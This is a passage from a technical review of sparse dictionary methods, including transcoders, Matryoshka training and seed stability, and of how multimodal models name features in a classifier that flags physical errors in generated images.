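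The same calculation would work for the plausibility classifier. If $d_i$ is the decoder column of feature $i$, the feature adds $z_i\,(w_2 \cdot d_i)$ to the sum that determines the verdict, provided that the transcoder predicts the hidden layer well. The weight $w_2 \cdot d_i$ is the same for every picture, so one could list the features weighted most strongly towards "error" without using a multimodal model. Tang and colleagues instead select error features by the annotations of the pictures that activate them. A weight near zero would be a good reason to ignore a feature, but a large one wouldn't prove that the feature concerns errors, since a feature that recognises photographs would also have a large weight.

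Dunefsky and colleagues also compared how interpretable transcoder and SAE features are. They took 50 random features from each of two dictionaries, a transcoder and an SAE, both trained on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, a small language model. They read the texts that activated each feature most, without knowing which dictionary it came from. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, a difference well within chance. However, 16 of the interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single word or word fragment regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder features.

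*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) found a clearer advantage for transcoders with an automated test. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from 40 texts that activate it. It then used the explanation to judge which of 100 texts activate the feature, half of which do. On Pythia-160M, with 32 active features, accuracy was 70.2% for SAE features and 78.7% for transcoder features. The explanations of transcoder features also remained more accurate on texts that activate the feature only weakly.

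The two studies trained their SAEs on different activations. Dunefsky and colleagues used the MLP's input, which is also the transcoder's input, and found little difference between the SAE and the transcoder. Paulo and colleagues used the MLP's output, so part of the transcoder's advantage in their study may come from using the MLP's input, not from having a different target. In the image pipeline, an SAE on $h_2$ has the same input as the transcoder, which is closer to the setup that found little difference.

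Most of Paulo and colleagues' results also concern skip transcoders, which have an extra linear path from input to output. They tested plain transcoders, the kind in the image pipeline, only on the smallest model. In that model, replacing the MLP with a plain transcoder damaged predictions more than using the SAE's reconstruction did.

### A test with a known answer

These studies can't show whether a dictionary has found the features the network really uses, because nobody knows what those features are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoided this problem by building a small language model whose features are known. They trained it on children's stories and forced each MLP to use only 8 of its 8,192 neurons at a time, so an MLP's output is a sum of 8 known vectors. Sparse dictionaries are supposed to recover this kind of structure. The neurons were also quite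 readable, scoring 0.866 on an automated test similar to the one above, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model of equal quality.

The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one MLP, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time. The SAE reconstructed the MLP's output from the output itself, while the transcoder predicted it from the MLP's input. The transcoder's normalised error was 0.01, against 0.038 for the SAE. For each true output vector, the researchers found the most similar decoder vector in each model's dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

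This is surprising, since the SAE's input already contains the activations it has to reconstruct. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can rebuild activations from convenient directions that the network doesn't use, whereas a transcoder has to reproduce what the MLP does to its input. The transcoder also did better when the researchers allowed 4 or 16 active features and when they used other sparsity rules, including nested dictionaries. This is evidence against the objection that it did better because it has the same form as the sparse MLP.

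### From language models to a two-layer image head

Much of this may not apply to the plausibility classifier. An MLP in a language model usually expands its input into a wide hidden layer and then combines the results, so a transcoder has to imitate two layers of computation. The image transcoder imitates a single step, in which each hidden number is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so there is much less hidden structure to discover.

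In the testbed, both dictionaries had to produce the same output, so an error of 0.01 is better than one of 0.038. Errors in the image pipeline can't be compared this way, because an SAE reconstructs $h_2$ while a transcoder predicts $h_1$.

The amount of training data also differs greatly. Paulo and colleagues trained their dictionaries on 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words), each with its own activations. The image pipeline gets only one embedding per picture, so Tang and colleagues would have had roughly 250,000 embeddings even if they used the whole LanSE collection.

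In vision, low reconstruction error may not even be a good sign that features are readable. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on features of image patches from three encoders. They adapted the automated readability test to images and checked the adapted test in a user study. The standard measures, including reconstruction error and sparsity, did not correlate with scores on the adapted test or with one another.

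The language studies therefore give some reason to expect that transcoder features are at least as readable as SAE features. They don't test whether transcoder features are more likely to concern a chosen topic, which is the reason for using transcoders here. That claim rests on the argument about targets and on Tang and colleagues' comparison, in which transcoders had a larger share of features that activate almost only on error pictures.

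### How well random dictionaries do

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version of the test, some features were much more common than others. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in these activations, which would normally count as a decent result. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost exclusively the most common ones. The fourth, a plain top-k SAE, recovered 43%.

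If image dictionaries behave the same way, frequent errors such as bad hands have a fair chance of getting their own features, but rare errors such as floating cups don't. The annotation loop already tends to miss rare errors, so the dictionary would make the problem worse.

The researchers then compared SAEs trained on real language models with versions in which part of the dictionary was random. They fixed the decoder vectors at random values, let them move only slightly from a random start, or fixed the encoder weights at random values. The table gives results for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, where 0.5 is chance. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering other facts.

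| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs. The baselines score 0.87 on automated interpretability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for the trained SAEs. This conclusion slightly overstates the baselines' performance, because the probing and editing figures come from different rows of the table and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. But the gaps are small enough that a good score on any one of these tests is weak evidence that a dictionary has found real features.

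The random encoder is the most relevant baseline for the image pipeline, because the pictures the multimodal model receives when it names a feature depend on the encoder, not the decoder. Random encoders did noticeably worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7. So training the encoder seems to matter, but a fair number of features look meaningful without it.

This could happen with pictures because CLIP gives similar pictures similar embeddings, so the 20 pictures furthest along a random direction will often have something in common. If several of them show tennis, a multimodal model can write a sensible name for an untrained feature.

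In a small check within the study, Korznikov and colleagues compared the pictures that activate trained SAE features with those that activate random ones, in four layers of a CLIP model. Some trained features were clearer, especially in layers 3 and 9, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The researchers judged this by looking at examples and did not compute a score. They also didn't test transcoders, and they warn that the gaps they measured may not transfer.

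### Two missing controls

Tang and colleagues compare their dictionary only with other trained dictionaries. Two further comparisons would show whether the dictionary and the annotations contribute anything.

The simplest alternative is to skip the dictionary and treat the 256 hidden units as features. The multimodal model could name them in the same way, and one could count how many activate mainly on error pictures. The case for the dictionary depends on single units mixing unrelated concepts. That is well established for language models, but nobody has shown it for this small classifier, which learned to answer a single yes-or-no question.

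The transcoder could simply copy the classifier's hidden units. If the hidden layer uses ReLU, as LanSE's does, each hidden unit has the same form as a transcoder feature before the top-k rule. At full size, the transcoder can use 256 active features to predict 256 numbers, so it could reach zero error by copying the hidden units into 256 of its features and leaving the other 1,792 unused. The smaller nested dictionaries discourage this because they allow fewer active features. The amount of copying is easy to check by comparing each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ with the rows of $W_1$. A cosine close to 1 would mean that the feature copies a hidden unit.

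The other control is to assign the "error" and "plausible" annotations to pictures at random, retrain the classifier, train a transcoder on it, and evaluate the features with the true annotations. The new classifier could memorise its training pictures, but it couldn't learn what errors look like. If the transcoder's dictionary still contained many features that activate almost only on error pictures, those features would have to come from what CLIP already represents, such as subjects that generators often get wrong. Similarly, Korznikov and colleagues note that SAEs find features even in language models with random weights.

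The best control would shuffle the annotations only among the 3,410 generated pictures and leave the photographs marked as plausible. The classifier could then still learn to recognise generated pictures, and would lose only the information about which of them contain errors. If, to use invented numbers, the real dictionary had 300 error features and this control had 280, the annotations of individual generated pictures would account for only about 20 of the 300. The control needs no multimodal model, because error features can be counted without being named. Going by the training times Tang and colleagues report, it would take about two hours on one GPU.

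## Nested dictionaries and the choice of size

The plausibility pipeline's dictionary has 2,048 features, but nothing about image errors determines that number. A dictionary with too few features combines different errors, while one with too many can split a single kind of error across dozens of features. Matryoshka training is meant to avoid this choice by training small and large dictionaries together.

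### One kind of error, several features

Suppose a generator often draws malformed hands in pictures of tennis, kitchens and streets. A small dictionary might have one feature for malformed hands. A larger one might instead have three, one for each setting, which researchers call feature splitting. Each of the three is easy to name, but the dictionary no longer has a feature for malformed hands in general.

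Feature absorption is harder to notice. The dictionary keeps its general feature for malformed hands and adds a specific one for malformed hands in tennis pictures. The general feature is then redundant on those pictures, and since only a few features can be active at once, training pushes it to zero there. Counting malformed hands with the general feature will therefore miss all the ones in tennis pictures.

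*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature activates on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer activates on "Lily", because that name now has its own feature.

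They also describe feature composition, where a single feature for "red triangle" replaces separate features for "red" and "triangle". Feature 104 in the plausibility dictionary, with its two phrases about tennis and distorted anatomy, could be an example of composition or splitting.

### The Matryoshka loss

An ordinary transcoder makes one prediction with its whole dictionary. A Matryoshka transcoder makes a prediction at each size $m$ in a list $\mathcal{M}$, using only the first $m$ features, and training minimises the sum of the squared errors:

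$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\| h_1 - \left(W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{0:m}\, z_{0:m} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}\right) \right\|^2.$$

The first few features contribute to every term, so they need to be useful without the later ones.

Suppose a dictionary has four features and sizes 2 and 4. The target has four numbers, for a malformed hand, tennis, a kitchen and a street, in that order. There are three pictures, one per scene, each with a hand value of 2 and a scene value of 1, so the target for the kitchen picture is (2, 0, 1, 0). If the first two features are "malformed hand" and "tennis", the prediction for this picture at $m = 2$ is (2, 0, 0, 0), with a squared error of 1. At $m = 4$ the kitchen feature is also available, and the error is 0.

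The table gives the average error over the three pictures for three possible dictionaries.

| Dictionary | Features 1 and 2 | Features 3 and 4 | $m = 2$ | $m = 4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | hands; tennis | kitchen; street | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Split | hands at tennis; hands in kitchens | hands on streets; unused | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Absorbed | hands except on streets; tennis | kitchen; hands on streets | 2 | 0 | 2 |

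An ordinary transcoder's loss is the value in the $m = 4$ column, which is the same for all three dictionaries. With a limit of one active feature per picture, only the split dictionary would still have zero error, so ordinary training under a tight limit leads to splitting. The Matryoshka sum is lowest for the general dictionary, as long as two features can be active.

However, the loss doesn't prevent absorption between features in the same group. Suppose feature 1 covers malformed hands except at tennis and feature 2 covers malformed hands at tennis, with features 3 and 4 as in the general dictionary. The sum is again 0.67. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) suggests that drawing the sizes at random during training may help, although fixed sizes gave slightly better results in the 2025 paper. The first group in the plausibility dictionary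 has 128 features, easily enough for both a general hand feature and a tennis version of it.

### Results on language models

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 features on the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with six other designs. To measure absorption, they trained a simple classifier to recognise words beginning with a given letter, such as E, found the features that represent this property, and counted how often those features failed to activate because a feature for a specific word had replaced them.

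With 40 active features on average, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a standard one. The Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per first letter and the standard SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

Another of their tests is closer to the tennis problem. They trained classifiers on deliberately biased data, in which a profession such as nursing always went with one gender, and then removed the features that represented gender. After the removal, the classifiers relied on profession considerably more when the features came from Matryoshka SAEs than when they came from the other designs. This is encouraging for separating "tennis" from "malformed hand", but the test depends on knowing which features are unwanted.

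Nesting seems to help readability less. In the 2024 experiments, the early groups were slightly easier for a language model to explain than ordinary features and the later groups slightly harder, with all scores between 0.84 and 0.88. The differences may be noise.

### A different kind of nesting on CLIP

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) trains SAEs on image embeddings, including those of ViT-L/14, the encoder in the plausibility pipeline. Its SAE is also called Matryoshka, but it nests the number of active features. It rebuilds each embedding from the strongest feature, then from the two strongest, the four strongest and so on, and training minimises a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors.

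This gives the general dictionary the highest loss instead of the lowest, because a specific feature such as "hands on streets" is the strongest one for its picture and rebuilds it alone. With levels of one and two active features in the toy example, the summed loss is 1 for the general dictionary, 0.67 for the absorbed one and 0 for the split one. Nesting by strength therefore does not prevent splitting or absorption, at least in this example.

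Zaigrajew and colleagues aimed instead to combine accurate reconstruction with sparsity. On ViT-L/14 embeddings of ImageNet pictures, an ordinary SAE trained with 64 active features left 17.2% of the variance unexplained, and one trained with 256 left 1.1%. One version of their own SAE left 0.7% unexplained with 83% of its 6,144 features at zero, so roughly 1,050 features were active per picture, more than the 768 numbers in the embedding. They validated names for 140 features in this version. They mention absorption as a possible reason why some features overlap, but did not measure it.

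### The settings for physical errors

Tang and colleagues use five nested sizes for the plausibility dictionary: 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 features. At each size, at most one eighth of the features can be active, which gives limits of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256.

It isn't clear which kind of nesting Tang and colleagues used. Their formula takes the first $m$ features, as in Bussmann and colleagues' method, but the accompanying text refers to "the top-m activated latents", which would be the strongest $m$ for each picture. On their poster, they call the five sizes "a nested sequence of sparsity budgets", which also sounds like nesting by strength. The separate list of top-k limits fits the formula better, since those limits would be redundant if the sizes, 128 to 2,048, were already the numbers of active features. The scripts they released should settle the question.

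With separate limits, whether a feature is active may also depend on the dictionary size. Bussmann and colleagues choose the active features once, from the whole dictionary, and use them at every size. If Tang and colleagues choose again at each size, "malformed hands" could be among the 16 strongest of the first 128 features but not among the 256 strongest of all 2,048. For the same picture, it would then be active in the small dictionary and zero in the full one.

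At full size, the limit on active features hardly enforces sparsity, because 256 active features could copy the classifier's 256 hidden units. The pressure to describe a picture with only a few features comes mostly from the smaller sizes. Features 1,025 to 2,048, half of the dictionary, appear only in the loss term for the full size, where the limit is loosest. A loose limit weakens the incentive for splitting and absorption, but it also makes training less likely to give each concept its own feature. Training may instead represent a malformed hand with many weakly active features.

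A list of up to 256 features is also too long to be a convenient diagnosis of a single picture. In LanSE, a picture typically activates 15 to 30 of the 5,309 named features.

### More features, but not necessarily more errors

Tang and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes and counted the relevant features. They called a feature relevant if at least 95% of the pictures that activate it are annotated as errors.

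| Dictionary size | Relevant features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 170 | 17.2% |
| 16,384 | 1,896 | 11.6% |

(170 out of 1,024 is 16.6%, so the first percentage may leave out features that never activate.) They describe this as a tradeoff in which small dictionaries give concentrated, reliable features and large ones cover more types of error.

The first half of this describes the percentages fairly, but the second half doesn't follow from the counts, because splitting also increases the number of relevant features. For example, if "malformed hands" activates on 1,000 pictures, 960 of which are errors, it counts as one relevant feature. If a larger dictionary splits it by scene into ten features, each with about the same share of errors, they count as ten, even though the generator makes no new kind of mistake.

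Bussmann and colleagues cite a study of language models in which a dictionary was doubled in size. Only a third of the features in the larger dictionary represented new concepts, and the rest were variants of features in the smaller one. If image dictionaries are similar, many of the 1,896 features are probably variants too. The largest dictionary also has almost two features for each of the 8,410 pictures in the classifier's training set, so it is hard to believe that each feature is a separate type of error.

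Tang and colleagues use nested sizes to get the benefits of both small and large dictionaries. They could check whether this works by reporting the share of relevant features separately for the first 128 features, the next 128 and so on. If nesting works as intended, the early groups should contain broad error types and the later groups narrower or rarer ones. The poster similarly claims that large budgets cover rare error modes, but it doesn't break the results down by group.

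They did not measure absorption either. They say this is much harder for images than for language because image representations are high-dimensional and continuous, but so are the activations of language models. The first-letter test is easy because everyone knows which words begin with E, whereas you can't tell from an annotation of "error" whether the picture has a malformed hand.

Other datasets do contain this information, such as GenBlemish-27K, which has a category for each marked error. One could train a classifier to recognise malformed hands from CLIP embeddings, find the feature that best matches it, and look at the pictures where the classifier correctly detects malformed hands but the feature is zero. Absorption has occurred if another feature, such as "hands at tennis", is regularly active on those pictures instead.

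### Retraining with another seed

Training a dictionary starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of top-k SAEs that differed only in the seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The proportion shared was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a run had no counterpart in any of the others.

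Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a feature with a clear name may not reappear. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, with 96 seeds and dictionaries of 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

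| Training | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Top-k | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Nested sparsity budgets | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

Nesting by sparsity seems to make features more reproducible but reduces accuracy somewhat. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite work that found better consistency with nesting by position, as in Tang and colleagues' formula. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee that the same features recur across runs.

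Vision models have the same problem. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained top-k SAEs on the image encoder DINOv2 with different seeds. When they matched the features of two runs as closely as possible, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5. They interpret this as roughly half of the concepts surviving a rerun, though a moderate change in every feature would give the same average.

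Their remedy was to build each decoder vector as a weighted average of real data points, which made the dictionaries much more similar. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that this happened because all the runs started from the same decoder. When they gave the runs different random starts on Pythia-160M, the remedy did worse than ordinary top-k training, so the problem doesn't have an easy fix yet. The average distance between features and their nearest counterparts fell only to about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for top-k training.

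Tang and colleagues don't report retraining the plausibility dictionary. It is much smaller than the language dictionaries, which should help, but it has far less training data and allows a much larger share of features to be active. The classifier also starts from random weights, so retraining it would change the 256 numbers that the transcoder predicts. A full test would therefore retrain both the classifier and the transcoder. Decoder vectors from different classifiers aren't comparable, but one could compare which pictures activate each feature.

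### Pooling many dictionaries

In the LanSE paper, Tang and colleagues propose their collection of 250 dictionaries as a solution to the instability of feature sets. Pooling makes it less likely that an error is missing because of one unlucky run. But it doesn't show which features are reproducible, since it treats a feature that appears in one dictionary the same as one that appears in all of them.

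It also creates near-duplicates. LanSE's analysis of a picture of two women crossing a street lists seven patterns, including two about human figures in various settings, two about transport in a city, and two about a stylised look. For another picture, the patterns include both frisbee throwing and catching outdoors and frisbee-related activities outdoors. LanSE's scores count active features, so an error with several near-duplicate features can be counted several times.

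Gerasimov and colleagues pool dictionaries more carefully. They remove near-duplicates, estimate how often each remaining feature reappears across runs, and build a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. LanSE instead filters features by how well their descriptions fit the pictures, which doesn't test whether the features are reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions could still score highly even though few features reappeared across seeds.

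### When a feature counts as a failure mode

A failure mode is a kind of mistake that a generator makes, so it shouldn't depend on the seed or size of the dictionary used to find it. Suppose one run produces features for malformed hands in tennis scenes and in kitchens, and another produces features for malformed hands holding long objects and holding round ones. All four names may be accurate, but only "malformed hands" is common to both runs, so it would be a mistake to tell a developer that the generator has a special problem with tennis.

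This situation may be common. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features together cover much the same directions from one run to the next, even though the individual features don't reappear. A group of related features may therefore be a better candidate for a failure mode than any single feature. The number of failure modes also becomes fairly arbitrary, since 170 and 1,896 could both describe the same generators.

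Training a transcoder takes about an hour, so Tang and colleagues could train ten with different seeds, group the features that activate on similar pictures, and report only the groups that recur. Recurrence wouldn't prove that a group concerns errors, because a feature that just detects tennis could also recur in every run. A strict recurrence threshold might also remove features for rare errors, such as floating cups, since unstable features in GPT-2 were active less than half as often as stable ones.

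## How a multimodal model names a feature

Even a feature that recurs in every training run is of little use to a developer until it has a name.

### Two questions about 20 pictures

Tang and colleagues send the top 20 pictures for each feature, with their captions, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice. (Their method section instead describes collecting the pictures above an activation threshold.)

For the first prompt, the model must name one thing that all the pictures have in common, in a single general phrase such as wildlife in natural habitats or strawberry desserts. The second prompt repeats the model's phrase and includes the proportion of the pictures that contain errors according to the annotations. It also lists the kinds of physical error to look for, including wrong numbers of fingers, unnatural poses, floating objects and impossible perspectives. The model must reply with a brief description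 of one error that the pictures share or with "No common errors".

For feature 243, the model's first answer was "The Existence of Textual Information" and its second was that the texts are distorted and not well-formed. The paper lists the feature under the error type "Text-distortion". The researchers presumably assigned that type in a later step, since neither prompt calls for one.

A multimodal model could easily describe a feature as responding to distorted text when it responds to any lettering, good or bad. If 95% of the generated pictures with lettering have garbled lettering, the top 20 pictures for such a feature would include 19 garbled ones on average, and all 20 would be garbled in 36% of cases. The model would be right that the text is distorted, but the distortion would not be what activates the feature. One could check this for feature 243 with photographs of ordinary shop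 signs. If they activate it as strongly as garbled signs do, the description is right only about the theme.

### What the prompts take for granted

The first prompt doesn't specify a reply for when the pictures have nothing in common. Any 20 pictures share something if it is described vaguely enough, so the model will name a theme even for a feature that responds to several unrelated things. The features that Tang and colleagues kept for LanSE include "Visual media depicting various subjects and scenes", which would fit almost any picture.

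LanSE's prompt for physics features is more of a problem because it states as fact that the pictures share a visual pattern that makes them physically impossible. The model has to choose between "Distortion" and "Structure" and explain its choice in at most 20 words, so it can't answer that there is no error. The prompt's examples of impossible structures are also faulty, since they include "one head on a single body".

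Some of the names look like attempts to comply with the prompt. One structure feature is called "Groups of people or musicians that are physically impossible to assemble in real life". Probably the feature responds to bands and the model had to think of something impossible about them. The four distortion features in the paper's examples are all named after styles, such as psychedelic or abstract. Another name covers "additional limbs, unrealistic body proportions, or multiple identical individuals in one frame", which could fit many different pictures. The paper shows too few of its 383 error features to tell how common such names are.

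The later prompt is better because it allows the answer "No common errors" and asks the model to be strict. But it still introduces the pictures as samples from a module trained to detect physical errors, which could encourage the model to find one. It also tells the model to focus only on the listed kinds of error, and the list doesn't include malformed text, which is how the model explained feature 243. The paper's main text includes a shorter prompt without these restrictions, so the published examples may come from that version or a similar one.

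A simple control would be to show the model sets of 20 random pictures that annotators marked as plausible and measure how often it reports a common error. With LanSE's prompt, it would report one every time if it followed the required format. The rate with the later prompt is unknown. Naming all 2,048 features took less than 20 hours, or about 35 seconds each, so testing a few hundred random sets would take only a few hours.

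### Themes that come from the captions

The transcoder reads only the image embedding, but the multimodal model also gets the captions. In the LanSE collection, the caption of a generated image is the prompt that the researchers gave the generator, so it may not match the image.

Suppose a feature responds to people in white clothes on grass. Most of its top pictures come from prompts about tennis, although several show no racquet or other sign of a match. Because the captions mention tennis, the multimodal model may well name the feature after it. A new picture of people in white at a garden party would then activate the feature and get a tennis label.

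Captions can also cause mistakes in the second step. If a prompt asks for three cups and the picture shows two, the generator has not followed the prompt, but two cups are physically possible. A model that sees both the caption and the picture might report the mismatch as an error.

One check is to name every feature again without captions and see which names change. Another is to swap the captions of two features, so that tennis pictures come with captions about kitchens, and see whether the theme in the new name matches the pictures or the captions.

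### Feature 648, the painting feature

For feature 648, the multimodal model gave the theme "Handdrawing or Painting Styles" and explained that the pictures "possess styles that identify them as implausible". The paper lists the feature under the error type "Style", and Tang and colleagues repeated the example unchanged on their 2026 poster. Yet the full version of the second prompt tells the model to ignore style and artistic choices.

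One reading is that the naming step failed. The model was given a set of paintings with no shared physical error and should have answered "No common errors", but it labeled their style as the violation, perhaps because the prompt biased it toward reporting one. On this reading, a stricter prompt or a better model would remove the feature from the list of errors.

Alternatively, the explanation may describe the classifier fairly accurately. Most of the plausible pictures in the classifier's training data are photographs, so it may well have learned to treat pictures that don't look like photographs as probable errors. "Styles that identify them as implausible" would then roughly describe what the feature contributes to the verdict. But the multimodal model has no access to the classifier's weights or verdicts, so it would have been right partly by luck.

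These readings are compatible, since the model could have broken its instructions and still described the classifier correctly. Giving the classifier human-made paintings of figures with normal anatomy would be a good test. If it rates them as errors and feature 648 is active on them, the second reading is right about the classifier. If it rates them as plausible, feature 648 may respond to something else in the generated paintings, such as distorted figures, in which case its name would be wrong.

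A developer shouldn't try to fix the style in either case, because a generator that produces a watercolour on request is working correctly. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that LanSE can't distinguish an intended style from an unwanted artifact without additional context. LanSE does at least group its style features separately from its physics features, whereas the examples for Matryoshka Transcoders list style alongside anatomy and distorted text.

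### What the strongest activations hide

Even with perfect prompts, the top 20 pictures for a feature may not be representative of all the pictures that activate it. If a dictionary allows 256 of 2,048 features per picture, the average feature can be active on one picture in eight. In a collection the size of the classifier's training set, that would be about 1,050 pictures, and the multimodal model would receive 2% of them.

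A feature tends to activate most strongly when everything it responds to is present at once. In an invented example, let $T$ be 1 for a tennis picture and 0 otherwise, and let $H$ be 1 for a picture with a malformed hand and 0 otherwise. Feature A has activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(2T + H - 1.5)$, so it responds mainly to tennis. Feature B has activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(T + 2H - 1.5)$, so it responds mainly to malformed hands.

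| Pictures | Number | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis, malformed hand | 300 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tennis, normal hand | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
| No tennis, malformed hand | 5,000 | 0 | 0.5 |

The top 20 pictures for features A and B all show tennis players with malformed hands, so both features will get the same name. But 77% of the pictures that activate feature A show normal hands, and 94% of those that activate feature B don't show tennis. Feature 104, with its tennis theme and distorted anatomies, could be like either one. If the share of errors in the second prompt covers all the activating pictures and not only the top 20, it can show that feature A often activates on normal hands, but it can't show that feature B's name is too narrow.

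Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, found a similar bias, which they call contextual bias, in two vision-language models. They named features either by showing a model the five top pictures or by steering. To steer, they gave the model a blank white image, added the feature's decoder vector to the activations inside the image encoder, and asked the model what was in the image. For one feature, the top pictures led to a name about a bird perched on a branch, while steering led to one about thin, intertwining branches with berries. The bird was probably in the top pictures because birds sit on branches.

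The researchers then examined the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most. When the top pictures had a heatmap showing where the feature was active, each of the two vision-language models gave an animal name to 125 features that steering had described as background. When the researchers covered the parts of the pictures where the feature was inactive, the number fell to 23 for one model and 19 for the other. The rate among ordinary features is probably lower, because the researchers picked the cases with the largest disagreement.

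The plausibility pipeline can't cover the background of a picture, because its features come from one embedding of the whole picture and have no location. For the same reason, it can't use the selection rule in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026), which drops pictures where the active patches are scattered over unrelated regions. It also can't use steering directly, because the transcoder's decoder vectors describe the 256 hidden values of a small classifier, and no language model has been trained to take those values as input.

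Steering alone is also not clearly better. Ferrando and colleagues generated pictures from each name and measured how often those pictures activated the feature more than random pictures did. For one of the models, the rate was 68% for names made with steering, 79% for names made with top pictures and heatmaps, and 84% for names made with both together.

### Weaker activations and near misses

The model would give features A and B in the example above different names if it saw 20 random pictures that activate each one. About 15 of the pictures for feature A would show tennis players with normal hands, and about 19 of those for feature B would show malformed hands outside tennis.

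Near misses are pictures that resemble a feature's top-activating pictures but don't activate it. Pictures of tennis players with normal hands are near misses for feature B, and they show that tennis alone isn't enough to activate it. Researchers could find candidates automatically by searching for pictures with similar CLIP embeddings and zero activation.

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much contrast helps. The researchers gave a multimodal model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about sparse features from two image encoders. For each feature, the model then had to say which of two similar test pictures activated it more, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows accuracy for one encoder, DINOv3, on a dataset of bird photographs and on ImageNet, which has more varied subjects.

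| Evidence about the feature | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text description written from top pictures | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top pictures | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top pictures and low-activating pictures | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus edited reconstructions | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The researchers made the reconstructions by raising or lowering one feature and decoding the result into a picture. In one example, the top-activating and low-activating pictures suggested that the feature represented pale tail feathers, but tail pose or flight would also have fitted. Raising the feature turned the tail white, which confirmed the pale-feather interpretation.

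Low-activating pictures helped much more with birds than with ImageNet, probably because bird photographs differ in small details. Physical errors are also small details, so the bird results are likely the better guide. But in every row of the table except the first, the model could look at the example pictures when predicting. Text descriptions written from the same pictures did worse, and the gap grew as the evidence improved. A feature name is a text description, so adding near misses to the naming prompt might help less than these figures suggest.

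Neuroscientists use the same kind of contrast. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes visual neurons in monkeys using the images that excite each neuron most and those that suppress it most, as predicted by a computer model of the visual cortex. A transcoder feature has no negative activations, but one could rank images in a similar way by the feature's value before the ReLU.

Some weak activations are probably noise. If a feature is slightly active on hundreds of pictures for no clear reason, the multimodal model may produce a vague phrase that covers them all. A sensible remedy would be to show the model how strongly the feature activates on each picture, so that it can give less weight to the weak ones.

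### Matching features to words

Some methods choose a name from a list of words instead of generating a description. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) uses CLIP to score how well each word fits each picture in a collection, then picks the word whose scores most closely follow a unit's activations across the pictures. Discover-then-Name (Rao et al., 2024) compares a feature's decoder vector with CLIP's text embeddings and picks the word with the closest embedding. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a version of CLIP whose features are sparse, and names each feature after the words that activate it most, from a vocabulary of 98,619.

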